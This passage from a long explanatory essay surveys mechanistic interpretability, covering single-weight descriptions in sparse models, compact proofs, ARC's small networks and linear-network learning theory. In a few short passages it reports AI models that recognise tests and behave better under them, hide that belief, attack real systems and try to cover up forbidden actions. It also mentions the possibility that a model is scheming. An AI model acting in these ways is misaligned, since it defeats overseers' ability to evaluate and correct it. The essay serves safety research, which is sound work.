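3. Have a language model write 100 short Python functions, each of which tries to identify these positions from the tokens.
4. Score each function and keep the best.

To score a function, they remove the weight everywhere except where the function says it matters:

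recovery = (loss without the weight − loss with it restored there) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They then restore the weight only where the function predicts that it doesn't matter, and call the result the inverse. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, and a weight passes at 0.75. A function may pick out at most half of all positions, because one that picked every position would recover everything. A function that picked 40% of positions at random would score about 0.4, so a weight with a clear effect shouldn't pass by luck alone.

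For one weight in OpenAI's sparse Python model, the best function only checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". It recovers 100% of the weight's effect, with an inverse of 0%.

A function could fit only the text it was written for, so the study tests each function on new text. The strictest test uses ten separate samples and requires an average score that is high and reliably better than chance. The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that pass.

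| Model | Original text | One new text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the study's abstract, 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description. Neither figure appears in the table's rows for the sparse models, where the strictest test gives 10 to 15%. The choice of language model shifts the rates by up to about 30 percentage points. The four models stayed in the same order throughout, so the gap between sparse and dense models is more trustworthy than any one percentage.

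The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they share an architecture and a dataset. In the sparse model, 9.6% of weights have descriptions that pass the test, compared with 1.5% in the dense model. Some of this gap may arise because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, which makes any description of that weight hard to test. Among weights with large effects, about a quarter pass in the sparse models, but the dense models have hardly any such weights to compare.

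Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zeros in a sparse model are trivially interpretable, so most of its weights have an explanation. This is true, but it mostly reflects how many of the weights are zero. In a model that is 99% zeros, 99% of the weights would count as explained before anyone had described a nonzero weight.

The descriptions are most informative when several weights feed the same neuron. One neuron in the sparse stories model fires on verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 non-zero input weights, and the study examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six of these raise the neuron's activation on verbs of speech, seven respond to commas and full stops, and others lower its activation on verbs of thinking, such as "believed". A description of the neuron alone would have recorded only the verbs of speech and missed that the neuron has to be suppressed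 on similar verbs. But some of the 20 descriptions fall short of the 0.75 mark, so the grouping relies partly on the reader's judgement.

Whether a weight counts as interpretable also depends on what the functions can express. One weight in the Python model stops the model from closing quoted text too early. If the function can use only the current token, the best score is −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close the text. Letting the function look back up to eight tokens raises the score to 0.83. A weight that depended on the subject of a paragraph would count as uninterpretable with either kind of function, even if a person could describe it in a sentence.

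### What counts as an explained weight

These methods can give different answers about when the same weight matters. In the "exactly one" network, the output weights are 1 and −2. Setting the −2 to zero changes the output only when both inputs are on, so in a single-weight study, that weight would matter when both inputs are on. VPD would treat the row (1, −2) as one piece. When both inputs are on, that piece outputs 2 − 2 = 0, so removing it changes nothing. Under VPD, the piece matters only when exactly one input is on.

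Both answers are correct because they come from removing different things. The −2 cancels the 2 from h1. Removing the −2 alone leaves the 2 uncancelled, whereas removing the whole row removes both. VPD's importances would therefore never show that h2 cancels h1, which is visible only in the numbers 1 and −2 inside the piece.

In VPD, an individual weight need not have any meaning of its own. The −1 in the "at least one" network is the sum of −2 from one piece and 1 from another, and only the pieces have explanations. This is sensible for dense models, where a single number in a matrix serves many purposes. But the explanations then depend on finding the right pieces, and different runs find different ones.

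Gao and colleagues make individual weights meaningful by building models with so few connections that each weight links two units a person can name. Explaining a weight then means saying what passes along that link and why the task needs it. This is the most demanding of the three standards, and so far it has been met only for small circuits in these purpose-built models.

The single-weight study requires much less. Its method finds when a weight is active but not what it computes, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge. In all three versions of the two-neuron network, the weight from h2 to the output matters exactly when both inputs are on, whether it is −2, −1 or 1, so the three descriptions would be identical. Neuron descriptions have the same gap, but it's easier to close for a weight because we can read the weight's value directly.

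## Whether a complete explanation could be short enough to understand

Researchers could go on explaining a model one circuit or one weight at a time until nothing was left to explain. The result might be about as long as the list of weights, and then nobody could take it in. Lillicrap and Kording expect this for any network that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Their argument has three steps:

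1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
2. The world that a capable network has to deal with has no compact description.
3. The weights store what the network has learned about that world, so no compact description of them can do the network's job.

### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, although people have long tried. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of Go have a heavy tail, meaning that someone who has learned a few of them would still play much better after learning the rest. The one-layer transformer that Turner and colleagues expanded has a similar tail of millions of connections that each help a little.

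A game can have many variations and still be easy to summarise, although Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty of Go partly to its huge number of possible games. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Large heaps allow an enormous number of games, but a player can follow one rule in all of them, which is to write the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leave the opponent an even number of ones in every column.

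Go has a short description of perfect play, which is to search every possible continuation and pick a move that wins whatever the opponent does, if there is one. This fits into a few lines of code, but no computer could ever finish running it. So "compact" has to mean both short and usable in a reasonable time. Nim has a description like that, but nobody knows of one for Go.

### What a network has to store

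Lillicrap and Kording use balloons to explain why the world is hard to compress. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. You can't work out any of these facts from the others, so each has to be stored separately.

They cite estimates that people know about 30,000 categories of objects and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A megabyte of plain text is about two novels. If each category took up a megabyte, the total would be 30 gigabytes, or roughly two lifetimes of reading for eight hours a day. Kimi K3's weights take up about 185 times as much space. Even if they were compressed a hundredfold and turned into plain English, they would take more than a lifetime to read.

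Smaller networks compress well, but compression hasn't made them easier to understand. According to Lillicrap and Kording, as of 2019 researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person could read that many numbers in a few days, but Lillicrap and Kording say the compressed networks are still not understandable in any meaningful sense.

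The step from an incompressible world to an incomprehensible network is less secure. Nobody can shorten a telephone directory with a million random numbers by much, but anyone can learn how to use it in a minute. A complete description of it has two parts, a short procedure and a long table:

length of description = procedure + number of entries × length of one entry

Lillicrap and Kording similarly separate compact principles from incompressible data. They count the architecture and the training rules as the principles, so they would rather explain how a network learns. But the same division could also exist inside a trained network, if it uses the same machinery for many facts.

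There is some evidence that networks contain both general procedures and small lookup tables. When Arora and colleagues studied questions about state capitals, changing one neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 cases. That neuron seems to belong to a procedure, since it does the same thing whichever state the question is about. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers partly by looking up the last digit, using a feature for "6 plus 9" that looks like an entry in a small table.

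A network stores both the table of facts and the procedure in the same matrices. Shone and Dunlap found that models usually spread a fact over many neurons, so there may be no clean way to remove the table and leave the procedure. One could test this by teaching a model thousands of invented facts and checking which neurons changed. If the procedure is separate, the neurons used for all 50 states should hardly change.

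A short description could also deliberately leave out most of the detail. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for brains or networks that do complicated things, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, while each cell in a brain may be unique. Parts of some networks are closer to interchangeable. InceptionV1's ten curve detectors share one pattern, each rotated to a different angle. But nobody has found a repeated pattern like that for most of what a language model has learned.

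Lillicrap and Kording allow that a short explanation may be possible if someone finds an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They suggest testing such a language by whether people can use it to write a powerful network directly as a program, without training it.

### Too long to read, but possible to search

People understand some things that are far too long to read. The core of the Linux operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and a programmer can repair one part of it without having read the rest. Lillicrap and Kording calculate that the human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and a doctor can look up the gene behind cystic fibrosis without knowing what most of the other genes do. Lillicrap and Kording value compact descriptions because such descriptions let engineers build variations on an idea, but engineers can also do this with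 a long program if they can find the right part.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A commenter replied that a searchable explanation might not be enough. Even if a person could answer any single question about a model by reading only the relevant details, they could not be certain of the answer without knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it, which requires the details the search left out.

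Programmers solve the same problem with barriers. An operating system stops one program from writing to another's memory, so someone repairing a text editor can ignore the web browser. A transformer has no such barriers because every layer writes to the same residual stream. The nearest substitute is to search for parts that override the answer. When Bushnaq and colleagues did this for the pronoun after "The princess lost", the explanation grew from six pieces to 150.

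A complete explanation could be useful even if it is too long to understand as a whole, as long as each question needs only a small part of it and there is some way to check that the rest doesn't affect the answer.

### Which kind of transparency is missing

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things people can know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out as a whole. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

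Anyone with the weights of a language model has almost complete run transparency, since they can record every activation. They can also read the code, which is short and mostly multiplies matrices. But the same code would run with any other weights, including random ones, so they can't learn from it how the model makes a verb agree with its subject.

Researchers lack functional transparency because they don't know which algorithm the trained network carries out. Without knowing the algorithm, they also can't say how the weights implement it. The account of modular addition explains both for one small network, giving the steps of the algorithm and showing where each one is in the weights.

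### How much a shorter proof costs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues found a way to measure what you lose by shortening an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they trained small transformers to pick out the largest number in a short list. They then proved that a given model is right on at least a certain share of all possible lists.

The simplest proof runs the model on every list. This gives the exact accuracy, but it means checking 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers, since each number can take 64 values. A shorter proof has to deal with many lists at once, which takes some knowledge of the mechanism. For example, if one can show from the weights that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, the proof doesn't have to try every combination of smaller numbers.

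"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" used 102 proof strategies to guarantee a minimum accuracy for small transformers trained from 151 different random starting points. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, and they seemed to need more understanding of the model. A more faithful understanding raised the accuracy that could be guaranteed. Trying to write a short proof is a useful test of an explanation because the attempt will fail if the explanation is vague or wrong.

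The main obstacle was patternless noise in the weights. As in the adversarial tests of parameter decomposition, many small effects usually cancel, but in the worst case they all add up in the same direction. A proof has to allow for that case, so a short proof can fail even for a model that almost never makes a mistake. The only way to repair the proof may be to go through the effects one at a time, which would make it long.

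### Understanding a network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, avoids this obstacle by asking for an estimate instead of a proof. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. They do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

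ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of the network's performance, calculated from its weights rather than from examples. One way ARC judges such an estimate is to compare it with random sampling. If a network is 95% accurate, testing it on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A good explanation should come at least as close with the same amount of computation.

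The other way, which ARC calls surprise accounting, is stricter. It measures surprise in bits, where correctly calling a coin toss is one bit. It adds up the surprise of every fact in the explanation that could have turned out otherwise about the weights, plus the surprise of whatever the explanation leaves out. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied. (Picking one network out of 1,024 would be ten bits.) Nobody knows exactly how much selection training applies, but it can't exceed the number of bits the weights take up.

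The ten-weight network reads two numbers, x0 and then x1, and has to point to the smaller one, which is the second-largest of two. It has two neurons, p and q, which start at zero and change after each number. ARC's analysis led to this tidy version, which anyone can write by hand:

new p = ReLU(−p + q + x)

new q = ReLU(p − q − x)

The score for the first position is p − q, and the score for the second is q − p. If the numbers are 3 and 5, p is 3 and q is 0 after the first number, and p is 2 and q is 0 after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network points to the 3. In general, the final value of p is ReLU(x1 − x0) and that of q is ReLU(x0 − x1), the same functions as g1 and g2 in the first section with the order swapped.

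The trained network has less tidy weights and makes a mistake on about one pair in 13,000. To explain this, ARC divides all possible pairs into six regions. Within a region, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is

a0·x0 − a1·x1

where a0 and a1 are positive numbers that depend on the region. In four of the regions, a0 and a1 differ, but in a direction that never changes which score is higher. In the other two, the network would be perfect if a0 and a1 were equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,048. It can therefore go wrong only when x0 and x1 are almost the same. Working out how often that happens gives one pair in about 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

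| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them are above or below 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of a0 and a1 is larger in four regions | 4 bits |
| That a0 and a1 almost agree in two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of selection, since it probably had to make a0 and a1 nearly equal. If each weight takes up 32 bits, the weights total 320 bits, so by this count the explanation is much more compact than the network.

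### Why 432 weights are too many

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical. The 432-weight network has 16 neurons and reads a list of ten numbers. Each neuron is either on or off for each number, so there are in principle 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Most of them probably never occur, but the weights take up only 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, so an explanation that used one bit per region would be longer than the weights themselves if it covered 14,000 regions. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to cover several regions with one calculation.

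For the larger network, ARC looked for features instead, and five of the 16 neurons turned out to be readable. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. If the list starts with 3, 5 and 4, their activations are approximately these:

| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, except that each leaves out one earlier number. Leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, so such comparisons can reveal where the largest number is and what comes second.

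Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that gets 99% of lists right, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. ARC therefore passes Lillicrap and Kording's test of writing a network directly as a program, at least for this small task. But the hand-built network has 22 neurons and, by its dimensions, 726 weights, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to its own. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have much denser connections, and the small errors in the descriptions of the readable ones grow as the features get more complicated. ARC still doesn't know how the trained network does the task.

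Readers of the post soon tried to explain the rest. One of them fitted the activations of four neurons with a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest had appeared. Another worked out which neurons are on at each step, which turns the rest of the calculation into multiplication by fixed tables. The network behaves quite differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. ARC replied to work like this by asking for an estimate of accuracy, with the patterns derived from the weights and not just observed in the activations. The second reader later derived formulas from the weights, but wasn't sure they were what ARC had asked for.

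ARC says that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. But a large model might do them in a tidier way, since it doesn't have to fit everything into 16 neurons. The hand-built network is easier to understand than the trained one although it has more weights, and Gao's sparse models also become easier to read when they are larger. Still, the 432-weight network is hard to explain even though it has no world knowledge to store and researchers can run it on as many lists as they like. So incompressible world knowledge, such as facts about balloons, can't be the only obstacle to explaining networks.

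ARC's standard also doesn't require that a person be able to understand the explanation. A computer could produce an excellent estimate of a network's accuracy through a calculation that nobody can follow. ARC accepts this and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

### Whether to keep trying for a complete explanation

Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the payoff would justify the attempt. The main reason is that different explanations of a model's behaviour can predict the same outputs. A model might behave well because it has good aims, or because it is scheming and has noticed a test. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. With a proper debugger, programmers often find that they made several wrong assumptions without noticing.

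Future AI systems will probably look very different from today's. If engineers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Gao expects an understanding of mechanisms to last longer than a fix found by trial and error.

The post also answers the complaint that nobody can measure progress towards full understanding. Simulation tests for descriptions and ablation tests for circuits already provide scores. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest such tests, so researchers use weaker ones and can raise the standard over time. A well-known circuit from 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLP layers. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

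That comparison makes the new method look better than it should, because the 2022 circuit came from an existing model, while the new ones come from models built to be readable. Gao acknowledges this and adds that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The next goal would be an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

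Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why its team gave up on complete reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress. Methods that replace activations with readable features still left large errors, which showed no sign of going away. When researchers remove part of a model, later parts often compensate for the loss, so the results are misleading. Models have also become harder to explain because they now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps.

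The team now starts from a practical task and tries the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this simple method.

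This shows that researchers can get useful results without anything close to a full explanation. But Google DeepMind also says the main weakness of such experiments is that subtracting a direction can have side effects. Some of the 8% could come from those side effects, and researchers can't tell how much without knowing what else the direction does. Gao's worry about fixes that nobody understands applies here.

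Google DeepMind wants to judge attempts at complete reverse-engineering by how well they do on practical tasks. It doesn't rule out that they could succeed with more time, and it doesn't want everyone to stop working on them. A critic in the discussion of the post objected that this standard would have ruled out the most important discoveries in science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another participant replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right about the history of science, but Google DeepMind is working to a ten-year deadline because it wants results in time to affect the development of advanced AI.

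A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says this is partly because a complete account has proved difficult, but more because the safety work has become urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Researchers also need to find out why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

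One tool for this work produces short, readable explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. The more accurately the second copy rebuilds the vector, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

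Each description covers one moment of one run, so it improves run transparency but doesn't identify the model's algorithm. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey does not consider tools that turn activations into text reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

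Other researchers have become more hopeful over the same period. Cammarata calls the retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than he had feared. He wants researchers to treat each neuron and circuit differently and have AI agents run experiments on them at scale, rather than look for a compact theory. The resulting explanation could be very long. Lillicrap and Kording had also considered that future AI systems might understand networks that people never could.

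If agents can search a long explanation, people need to read only the answers to their questions, but they also need a reason to trust those answers. ARC's standard could help because anyone can compare an estimate of a network's accuracy with the measured accuracy, even if they can't follow the explanation that produced the estimate.

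## The proposal to explain training instead of weights

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a capable trained network has any compact description, so they proposed trying to understand its training instead. They were mainly thinking of brains and advised neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

### What the proposal covers

Lillicrap and Kording list four things that engineers can write down in small equations or a short recipe: the architecture, the loss function, the learning rule and the optimisation procedure. The training data can't be condensed this way. A person could hear the contents and label of every image in a training set and still not understand the set as a whole. Lillicrap and Kording therefore look for understanding in those four things, which they treat as principles.

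They give two main reasons for calling this understanding. First, lecturers teach these recipes to students, who gain a meaningful grasp of them. Second, the recipes let people build things. Someone who knows how an image classifier was trained can change the loss or the architecture and train a network for another problem, while someone who has only the finished weights can do little with them beyond the original task. This second argument has lost some force since 2019, because people now adapt downloaded models to many new tasks. But they usually do so by training the models further, which takes knowledge of learning rules and loss functions.

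For brains, the genome would supply the principles, by setting up the anatomy and the learning rules, and experience would supply the data. Researchers who map brain wiring would then concentrate on large-scale anatomy and repeated patterns more than on which neuron connects to which. Those who record neural activity would ask what objective, architecture and learning process could have produced it.

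Lillicrap and Kording offer this proposal only as the best approach for the moment. One difficulty is that most of what a network learns comes from its data. Two networks trained with the same hundred lines of code, one on French novels and the other on Python programs, will differ in nearly everything anyone would want explained. An explanation of training therefore has to show how structure in the data turns into weights. A theory does this exactly for one simple class of networks.

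### A theory of training that can be solved

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with no non-linear function between the layers. Such a network multiplies its input by W1 and then by W2, so it can't compute anything a single layer couldn't. But it learns differently from a single layer, and the equations describing how it learns are simple enough to solve.

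Suppose a network with two inputs has to learn these two outputs:

y1 = 2·x1 + x2

y2 = x1 + 2·x2

Adding the equations gives y1 + y2 = 3·(x1 + x2), and subtracting them gives y1 − y2 = x1 − x2. The task therefore has two separate strands, which are to triple the sum of the inputs (strength s = 3) and to keep their difference unchanged (s = 1). Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds such strands in any dataset, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs.

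The next step is to follow a single strand, which passes through a weight w1 in the first layer and a weight w2 in the second. The strength the network has learned so far is a = w1·w2, and the error that remains is s − a. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

τ·dw1/dt = w2·(s − a)

τ·dw2/dt = w1·(s − a)

The constant τ sets the time scale, and it is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other one, so when both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. If they start out equal, the rule for differentiating a product gives

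τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, and slow again as a approaches s. Moving everything with a in it to one side and integrating from the starting value a0 gives the time needed to reach any level, and rearranging that gives the whole curve:

t = (τ/2s) · ln[ a(s − a0) / (a0(s − a)) ]

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a0 − 1)·e^(−2st/τ))

Starting from a0 = 0.001, the strong strand reaches half its final strength at t = 1.33τ and the weak one at t = 3.45τ. The table shows both strengths over time. Its last column gives the effect of x2 on y1, which is half the difference between the two strengths and should end at 1.

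| Time (in units of τ) | Strand with s = 3 | Strand with s = 1 | Effect of x2 on y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

At t = 2τ, the network has learned 98% of the strong strand and 5% of the weak one. It treats the two inputs as nearly the same, so it greatly overestimates how much x2 affects y1 until it learns the difference between them. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) compares such temporary errors with those of children who believe that worms have bones. Partway through training, the paper's network predicts to some degree that a salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals share before it has learned to separate fish from birds.

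In a network with a single layer of weights, each strand instead follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so both reach half strength at t = 0.69τ and the effect of x2 on y1 never overshoots. The order of learning comes from the second layer, even though that layer doesn't let the network compute anything new.

The theory also makes predictions about data. When items belong to a family tree, the broad distinctions have the largest strengths, so the network separates animals from plants first and birds from fish later. For a category hidden in noise, Saxe and colleagues worked out when a network can find it at all:

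coherence = signal-to-noise ratio × (items in category × features in category) / √(all items × all features)

The network does not learn the category if its coherence is 1 or less. In a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 features with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items that share 30 features has a coherence of only 0.71, so the network does not learn it.

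These solutions assume uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that are either very small or specially arranged. In the 2013 simulations, the curves also reasonably approximated a non-linear network that learned 32 patterns with 1,000 features each, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. Researchers are still extending the theory, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) adds the random noise that real training has.

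### The weights it leaves open

So we know what this network will compute, when it will learn each part of it and what mistakes it will make on the way. We still don't know its weights. Take any invertible matrix R, meaning one whose effect another matrix R⁻¹ can undo. Replace W1 by R·W1, and W2 by W2·R⁻¹. The network now computes

(W2·R⁻¹)·(R·W1) = W2·W1

which is what it computed before. The hidden neurons, however, may respond to quite different things. Here are three networks that all compute y1 = 2·x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 + 2·x2 exactly.

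| First neuron, n1 | Second neuron, n2 | y1 | y2 | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 | 2·n1 + n2 | n1 + 2·n2 | 12 |
| 1.22·(x1 + x2) | 0.71·(x1 − x2) | 1.22·n1 + 0.71·n2 | 1.22·n1 − 0.71·n2 | 8 |
| 1.37·x1 + 0.37·x2 | 0.37·x1 + 1.37·x2 | 1.37·n1 + 0.37·n2 | 0.37·n1 + 1.37·n2 | 8 |

A researcher would describe the first network's neurons as copies of the inputs, and the second network's as a sum detector and a difference detector. Each neuron in the third network responds mostly to one input and a little to the other.

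The starting weights determine which solution training reaches. In the equations for a single strand, w1² − w2² never changes during training. With s = 3, weights that start out equal both end at √3, or 1.73, so their product is 3. If w1 starts at 2.83 and w2 at zero, the difference of squares is 8, and training ends with w1 = 3 and w2 = 1, which give the same product.

A network trained from small starting weights ends up close to the smallest total of squared weights that can do the task, which is 8 here. Knowing only that the starting weights were small therefore rules out the first network, but not either of the other two, since a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. The similarity between two inputs' hidden activations is the same in both of these networks. For example, if one input is x1 alone and the other is x2 alone, the overlap between their hidden activations (multiplying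 matching entries and adding the results) is 1 in both networks and 0 in the first. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, networks trained from different small random weights also had different neurons but nearly identical patterns of similarity. With large starting weights, the patterns of similarity differed too.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines how far this freedom goes by describing every two-layer linear network that solves a given task. In one example, the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted for all the items, yet the network makes no more errors on its training data than the others do. Such networks can also perform well on new data and tolerate noise in their inputs. They can't tolerate noise in their weights, because a network that still works after small random changes to its weights has to organise its hidden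 layer around the task.

### Reordered neurons and two ways to compute "exactly one"

ReLU removes most of this freedom. Mixing two neurons before a ReLU gives a different result from mixing them afterwards, so an arbitrary R no longer cancels out. The most obvious freedom left is to reorder the neurons and move their weights with them. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that a layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways. For a network with several hidden layers, the total is the product of the numbers for each layer. The 512 neurons of the transformer that does addition modulo 113 can be ordered in 512! ways, a number with 1,167 digits.

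The huge number of possible neuron orders matters less than it seems to. Reordering neurons changes their numbering, but each neuron keeps its inputs, outputs and description, so one explanation covers every order. Rotations are a more serious problem because they change what a neuron responds to, and transformers still allow some of them. For example, rotating an attention head's queries and keys in the same way leaves every attention score unchanged.

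Reorderings and similar changes do not alter the function a network computes, but training can also produce networks that compute different functions. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two ReLU neurons on the "exactly one" task from random starting points. They got six solutions, which fall into two families. The two families give the same outputs on the task but different outputs on other inputs, and their patterns of similarity are almost unrelated.

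Of the two hand-built networks from the first section, the one with h1 and h2 outputs 1 when both inputs are 0.5, while the one with g1 and g2 outputs 0. An account of the data, architecture, loss and learning rule would be the same for both.

Spare neurons add further variety. Theiss and colleagues added a neuron with an output weight of zero to one of their solutions, duplicated it and rescaled the copies. The new neurons fire but contribute nothing to the output, yet they changed the network's pattern of similarity so much that it resembled that of the opposite family. If training picks the network with the smallest weights among all those that compute the same function, then under certain conditions only one pattern of similarity remains, and features count in it according to how much they contribute. Real training often includes a small penalty on large weights, which favors such networks,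 but nobody has shown that this penalty is enough to give a language model the smallest weights that compute its function.

### Programmes for a general theory

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues argued that deep learning will get a real theory and that parts of it already exist. They call the theory "learning mechanics". Linear networks are one of its solvable cases, much as the hydrogen atom is for quantum mechanics.

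One of the better examples concerns the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up closer to it. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, and they get further away with every step. The dividing line is λ = 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks using the whole dataset for each step, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Theorists can explain why it stays there, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

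Other results are already useful to engineers. One theory shows how to change the learning rate with a network's width, so a company can tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. Simple power laws relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. No theory can robustly predict the exponents of these laws in realistic settings, but Simon and colleagues expect this problem to be solved within ten years.

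These results all concern summary quantities such as the loss and the curvature. Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions for the average case, and they call a theory that tracks individual weights in practical systems "all but hopeless". Even a rule they cite about the first layer's weights describes only the product W1ᵀW1, which is identical for the second and third networks in the table above.

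A theory can even predict a network's performance correctly without explaining what its neurons do. In one version of the limit where layers become infinitely wide, which researchers call the "lazy" regime, each neuron hardly changes during training, but many tiny changes add up to a new output. The mathematics predicts the trained network's behaviour very well, although its neurons still respond almost as they did when their weights were random. Another version of the limit lets neurons learn features, but *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that theories of that limit describe the features only implicitly, through equations for summary quantities.

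Some work does deal with a particular trained network. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a limit, calculated for a network's actual weights, on the gap between its loss on training data and its loss on new data. But it takes those weights as given, and a small gap doesn't explain how the network gets its answers.

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a working model of a brain could be as compact as the physical description of a gas. For trained networks, learning mechanics predicts quantities comparable to temperature and pressure, but it doesn't provide a compact working model or describe what a network has learned about a subject such as balloons. Simon and colleagues consider it too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself. They hope it will be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology.

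### How it works and how it came to be so

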